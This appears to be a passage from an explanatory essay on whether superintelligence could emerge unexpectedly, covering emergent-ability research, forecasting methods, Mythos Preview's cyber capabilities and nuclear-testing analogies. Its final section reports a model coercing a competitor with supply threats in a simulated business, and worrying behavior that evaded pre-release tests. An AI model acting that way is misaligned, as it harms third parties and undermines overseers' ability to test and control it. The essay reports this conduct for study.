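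The dispute matters less than it may seem for someone worried about an accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that people usually care whether the whole answer is right, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Its literature search found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to over 90 percent accuracy in one step. The two it describes, a set of math word problems and a deliberately tricky test of judgment, both involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more. Compute increases that large have been rare, but a God chip would allow a much larger one.

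### Forecasting sudden abilities

When such abilities appear depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting values, and their results fell into a high group and a low group. A slightly larger model that happens to land in the high group can look like a breakthrough.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which some of the smallest models never learned to do. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. When a model learned a task, its chance of giving the right answer rose abruptly, at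 the same time as it learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave that version most of the missing ability.

One small trial model is a poor guide to what a large one will learn. If three in ten small models acquire an ability, a developer who trains only one has a 70 percent chance of missing it, while a developer who trains ten has about a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰).

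A developer can also make an ability appear early in a small model by giving the model extra training on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a method that uses this effect to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. To cover a hundredfold increase this way, a developer could train three intermediate models, with about 1.6, 6.3 and 25 times the original compute. Together they would use a third as much compute as the final run. That is a lot, but a company that has just received a hundred times as much compute could spare it.

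Signs inside a model may give warning of a new ability during the training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting values. Each suddenly learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler mechanism, which looks back one token, always formed first. Once it formed, Howe could predict when the ability would appear, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 percent of the run. The training loss allowed only 50 steps' warning.

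The forecasts also held for models with new settings. The predicted interval contained the right time in 10 of 10 runs in one test and 9 of 10 in another. But when Howe designed an artificial language to fool the method, the simpler mechanism formed in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. To avoid false alarms, Howe also had to check for early signs in the models' behavior. The work is one author's preprint. The method also needs a known mechanism to look for, and nobody knows which mechanisms would come before superintelligence.

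### Surprises in a deliberate project

Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so the most plausible accident is that one of them gets there sooner than it expected. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could turn software flaws into working attacks, although the company had not specifically trained it to do so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The paper, written by Anthropic employees, attributes the change to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

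The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, though models were already improving rapidly in this area. In the model's safety report, Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" on many other tests. The company noticed the new ability before release and gave access only to selected partners. But Mythos Preview did so well on the older security tests that they were no longer much use, and the team had to look for undiscovered flaws in real software. If its tests are too easy, a developer can notice that a model has improved without being able to measure by how much.

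Nuclear physics offers two examples of what can happen when a deliberate project approaches something new. Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial reactor, shows how people can cross a threshold under control. Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons as the pile grew. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below one, a chain that starts with one fission has an average total of

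1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

fissions before it dies out. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron count therefore climbs steeply near the threshold, while its inverse falls toward zero. By plotting the inverse against the number of layers, the team could estimate how large the pile had to be.

On 2 December 1942, George Weil withdrew the pile's last control rod a little at a time, and Fermi compared the neutron count with his predictions after each step. Eventually the count stopped leveling off and kept rising. The team let the pile reach about half a watt, then shut it down. They had time to do so because slightly under 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds or minutes after fission, which slows the growth of a reaction just above the threshold.

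Yudkowsky used the reactor to show how a tiny change in k can have a huge effect. The history of the pile also shows that people can sometimes measure the approach to a sudden effect. But Fermi had a theory, a single number to watch and an instrument that tracked it, while AI developers have no such number for superintelligence. The closest equivalent may be a very rough estimate of how strongly AI feeds back into AI research.

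Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, went much less well. On 1 March 1954 the bomb exploded with the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times the predicted 6 million. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which made up about 40 percent, and expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron.

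Tritium fuses easily with the deuterium in the fuel, and the neutron released can cause further reactions. More than half of the lithium, which the designers had treated as nearly inert, was fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Five weeks later, in the same series of tests, the designers of another bomb expected a yield of about a million tons and got 110,000. Experts in a well-funded program had badly misjudged the size of an explosion, once too low and once too high. But they had built both bombs deliberately, and they knew that Castle Bravo would be enormous.

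Castle Bravo was the first test of a bomb of its design with this fuel, so no earlier explosion had exposed the mistake about lithium-7. An AI developer would take a similar risk by using a hundred times the usual compute on a training method it had never tried on a small model. The comparison is limited because a developer can stop a training run, whereas a bomb explodes too quickly for anyone to intervene. The size of the error also doesn't carry over to intelligence in any obvious way. If a forecast overestimated the training compute a model needed by a factor of 2.5, the model would arrive about seven months early, assuming compute kept growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year. That would be a serious surprise only for a company whose models were already close to superintelligence.

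### Could a small group do it unawares?

A small group would have fewer people to run tests and less reason to expect anything dangerous, so it could more easily fail to notice that it had built a superintelligence. Whether it could build one at all depends on how much compute that takes. The table shows how long ten God chips, each a hundred times as fast as an H100, would take to complete training runs of different sizes if they always ran at full speed.

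| Training compute (operations) | Example | Time on ten God chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² | Byrnes's guess for a brain-like AI | 6 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 8 months |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | A run that could be feasible by 2030 | 6,300 years |

The last figure comes from a forecast cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence, but if superintelligence needs anything close to it, ten God chips would be far too few. If Byrnes is right, hardware would not be the obstacle. But the researchers he has in mind would be trying to copy how the brain learns, so even if they succeeded sooner than they expected, they would hardly be surprised by what they were building.

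Someone could also stumble on such a method while working on something else. Google DeepMind expects most money and talent to stay with current methods as long as those keep improving, which leaves fewer people to find an alternative. It also concedes that the rising cost of current methods gives people a reason to look for cheaper ones.

A small group would need hardly any hardware if it found a much better way to use a model that a large company had already released. Google DeepMind calls this "potentially destabilizing", because users everywhere could suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. This kind of accident is easier to imagine than a small laboratory building a superintelligence itself, because the large company would have done nearly all the work. The released model would still have to be capable enough for a new way of using it to make the difference.

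### Unintended behavior is a different problem

AI systems already do things their developers didn't intend. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, while running a simulated business, made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies to control prices. This is evidence that a capable model can use its abilities in unwelcome ways, but not that a model can become vastly more capable without anyone noticing. A developer can know how good a model is at business and still be surprised by its methods.

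Tests can miss unintended behavior. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank IST, reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely for autonomous work. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterward, while Anthropic was monitoring that use, because long tasks on connected computers had been hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved.

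A short review could miss an unexpected ability for the same reason, if the ability appeared only in long projects. A chip a hundred times as fast would let a 24-hour review cover 100 days' worth of a model's work, as long as the model didn't have to wait for people or outside websites.
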